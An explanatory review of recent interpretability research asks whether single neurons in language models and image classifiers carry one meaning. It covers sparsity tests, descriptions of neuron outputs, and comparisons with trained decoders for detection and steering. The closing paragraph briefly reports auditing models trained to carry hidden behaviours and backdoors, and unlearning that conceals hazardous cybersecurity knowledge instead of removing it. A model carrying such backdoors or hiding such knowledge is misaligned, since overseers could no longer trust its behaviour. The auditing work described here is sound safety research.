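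The estimate also depends on what counts as related. One neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. It also seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word was "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it covered only the preceding text. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity. Cammarata warns against relying too much on the 90% figure and says it is in the essay because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

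### InceptionV1 retrained

Cammarata also disputes some of the best-known evidence for superposition, which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and one famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature stored this way.

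In a more direct test, Cammarata retrained the network with the same model size and training data but added architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. In the new network, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had broader neurons, such as a single car neuron where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. They did not have more neurons that mixed unrelated concepts, which counts against the idea that networks mix concepts when they run out of neurons.

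This is good evidence that such a classifier does not need to mix unrelated concepts, if we accept Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, because the retrained network has different weights and a different architecture. For the original, Cammarata relies on tracking the least legible neurons through training in the old design, where they grew into neighbouring territory.

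SAEs have found features in InceptionV1 that are not apparent from its individual neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that fill gaps among the known ones. These fit Cammarata's view fairly well, since a detector for an in-between curve is closely related to its neighbours. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts, which is harder to reconcile with that view unless the parts turn out to be related.

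Linsefors offers another argument against superposition among MLP neurons in language models. Breaking a model's weights into components yielded fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. If a block computed many more features than it has neurons, one would expect more active components than neurons.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2 nats per token, it would rise by 0.058 nats, and the probability of the correct next token would typically fall by about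 6%.

Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This seems to justify ignoring weak activations, which often look incoherent, but it doesn't fully explain the poor ratings neurons received in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study. An activation above the 97th percentile can still be far below the maximum. If a neuron exceeds a tenth of its maximum on 3% of tokens, its top 3% covers nine tenths of the range from zero to the maximum. Bricken and colleagues sampled that range evenly, so many of their examples may have been strong by the percentile standard. Their model was also much smaller.

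Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations differently. They traced which earlier neurons caused an activation and which later neurons it affected, then sorted activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that had much larger effects than the others. One neuron responds to Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

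AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model predicted strong activations token by token. Putting the predictions in place of a removed neuron undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair.
- A model wrote new text from the description, and this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

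The first test is the easiest to pass. Suppose a neuron activates on one in every 10,000 passages, the activating passages are all about rivers in Colorado, and the neuron's description is "the American West", which fits one passage in 50. The judge would accept every activating passage and wrongly accept only 2% of random ones, so its accuracy on an equal mixture would be 99%. Yet only one in 200 of the passages that fit the description would activate the neuron. To expose the error, the test would need passages about the American West that don't mention Colorado's rivers.

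Predicting the activation on each token is a more demanding test, but overly broad descriptions can still pass it. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on scoring SAE features, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only in some contexts. A simulator that marks every "stop" can still produce predictions that correlate highly with the feature's activations. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the network's performance the predictions restored, so false positives that harmed the network's output would have lowered the score. Passing the third test shows that a description captures something that strongly activates the neuron, but a neuron that also responds to something unrelated could pass too.

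### The neuron that adds "John"

Grouping activations by their connections shifts attention from a neuron's inputs to its function. Shone and Dunlap go further and define a neuron's meaning mainly by what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron with activation a adds a × w, where w is a vector that stays the same on every input. The sign of a determines whether this contribution points in the direction of w or the opposite direction.

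They read these vectors as words using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method to find the concepts that a model is poised to put into words. A Jacobian measures how small changes in a layer's activity affect later activity. Averaging Jacobians over many positions in text gives one linear map per layer, which researchers can use to turn a vector such as w into a list of likely words. The reading is approximate, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute enough noise to corrupt the average.

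The change of definition matters for one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. On both prompts, it makes "John" more likely as the next word, although it seems to combine hacking with the Bible when judged by what activates it. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the vector that carries "John" is −w. An automated description based on the text that activates the neuron does not mention John.

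Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would not raise this figure, because it never adds both at once.

They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many neurons that can still be interpreted individually, a possibility that both sides of the original dispute tend to overlook.

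The idea of defining a unit by its effects predates 2026. Bricken and colleagues had observed that the features of their one-layer model could be read as actions as well as responses. One feature was most active on "the" in mathematical text, but it was also active on words such as "special" and "this". It predicted noun phrases, which can follow all of these words.

But if we add a causal requirement to the unit-level definition, a neuron must both match a concept and have the corresponding effect. A definition based on contributions requires only the effect. Someone who sees the John neuron become active learns that the model is more likely to write "John", but not whether the text is about passwords or the Bible.

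### How easily a neuron can have one job

Part of the new result holds by construction. Because w is fixed, each pole of a neuron pushes the residual stream in the same direction on every input, as a randomly chosen vector would. But w need not correspond to one concept that people can recognise, since it could promote "John", "Tuesday" and "copper" together. The 1% figure is informative because it addresses that possibility, though it depends on how broadly one interprets "related".

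The word "John" also resembles the labels for which a decoder's success was guaranteed, because language models learn to predict the next word. The John neuron is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where one would expect to find parts that promote particular words. But training does not require a single neuron to promote "John", because many neurons could do so together without any of them having a readable vector. Finding a single John neuron is therefore a stronger result than the decoder's success, but finding a single neuron for an abstract concept in an early layer would be more surprising.

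Cammarata's standard has a different weakness. "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only through "diy". If such an indirect link is enough, a clever enough judge could connect almost any two things through a chain of links. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts might count as having one job if it had developed by way of "jaguar". Researchers can limit this freedom by checking earlier stages of training to see whether the neuron once responded to the middle link.

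The modes of Tigges and colleagues leave less room for inventing a meaning, because they depend on how the network processes an input and not only on whether a person sees a resemblance. The descriptions also have to predict something. These tests fail for some neurons. A fair reading of the 90% figure is that most poles have a main theme with related extensions, which is a weaker claim than that each pole matches one concept.

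The figures from 2023 and 2026 therefore don't measure the same property. They come from different models and different judges, and the standard has changed from matching a neuron's activity to describing its function. The new figure is also compatible with the finding that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, since most neurons could have a recognisable function while most features have a clearer one. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a difference of this kind when they compared neurons with transcoder features over the whole range of activation.

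### Neurons needed per token

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questions whether the sparsity result holds beyond the one model that Tigges and colleagues tested. The study covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each MLP block. It allows the same 2.9% rise in loss and measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token.

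| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed for a prediction falls as models grow. In Gemma 3, it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons in the model increases 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million. Each prediction therefore involves many more neurons in larger models.

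Each of the 286,000 neurons could still have a single meaning, but these numbers make it harder to explain a prediction by listing its neurons. The 200-neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues are compatible with these numbers, since they only had to reproduce one grammatical choice, while the neurons counted here had to preserve the model's predictions on general text.

In dense models, descriptions based on the strongest few per cent of activations could leave out moderate activations that the network relies on. Even the largest Gemma 3 model needs more than a fifth of its neurons on each token, whereas Tigges and colleagues kept only 7.8%.

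The 7.8% also excludes the Qwen model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the required share to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less so than at 7.8%.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, and those tokens may already be alike. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the effect may be smaller there.

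### The choice of test prompts

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a separate concern about which texts the researchers sampled. One purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's description may fit ordinary documents and still fail in those situations. testingthewaters proposes tests on jailbreak attempts, system prompts, nonsense text, strings that are known to make models behave strangely, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A useful explanation should also reveal more about the model's behaviour than one could learn by reading the prompt.

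The Colorado neuron shows how sampling could miss a second mode. If that mode accounted for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The neuron would appear to have one meaning, and the description would work well on most text. If the rare mode mattered only in jailbreaks, even a larger sample of ordinary documents might not reveal it.

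This objection also applies to decoders and SAEs, since both learn from a particular set of texts. The objection is that a test is missing, so the descriptions may still be right. But the claim that a neuron has "one job" covers only a certain range of inputs, much as a unit's IoU depends on the images in Broden.

### Neurons against trained decoders

Single neurons can compete with decoders on practical tasks, whether or not they have single meanings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the two on detecting harmful text and on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, so the choice needed no labelled examples.

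For detection, the neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers' advantage is expected, since a decoder can use the same neuron along with others. The neurons' advantage over the searches is more informative, since it suggests that the neurons respond to more than the presence of certain words.

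Steering gave a closer result. The usual method adds a multiple of some vector v to the residual stream h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and researchers normally train v on examples. Shone and Dunlap instead used a neuron's output vector w, which changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model itself switches on in certain contexts.

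Neurons therefore compared better with trained methods at changing the output than at recognising the input. This fits the claim that a neuron's contribution is easier to interpret than the conditions that activate it. It also makes sense because the network already uses the vector w to affect later layers. The comparison shows only that a good steering vector is often available without training one, not that neurons are the best units for steering.

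Neurons also make it easier to study how a model changes, because a researcher can compare each neuron before and after finetuning. Learned dictionaries, according to Arora and colleagues, take a lot of compute to apply throughout training. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in models that had gained hidden behaviours, including backdoors, through training, which helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how.
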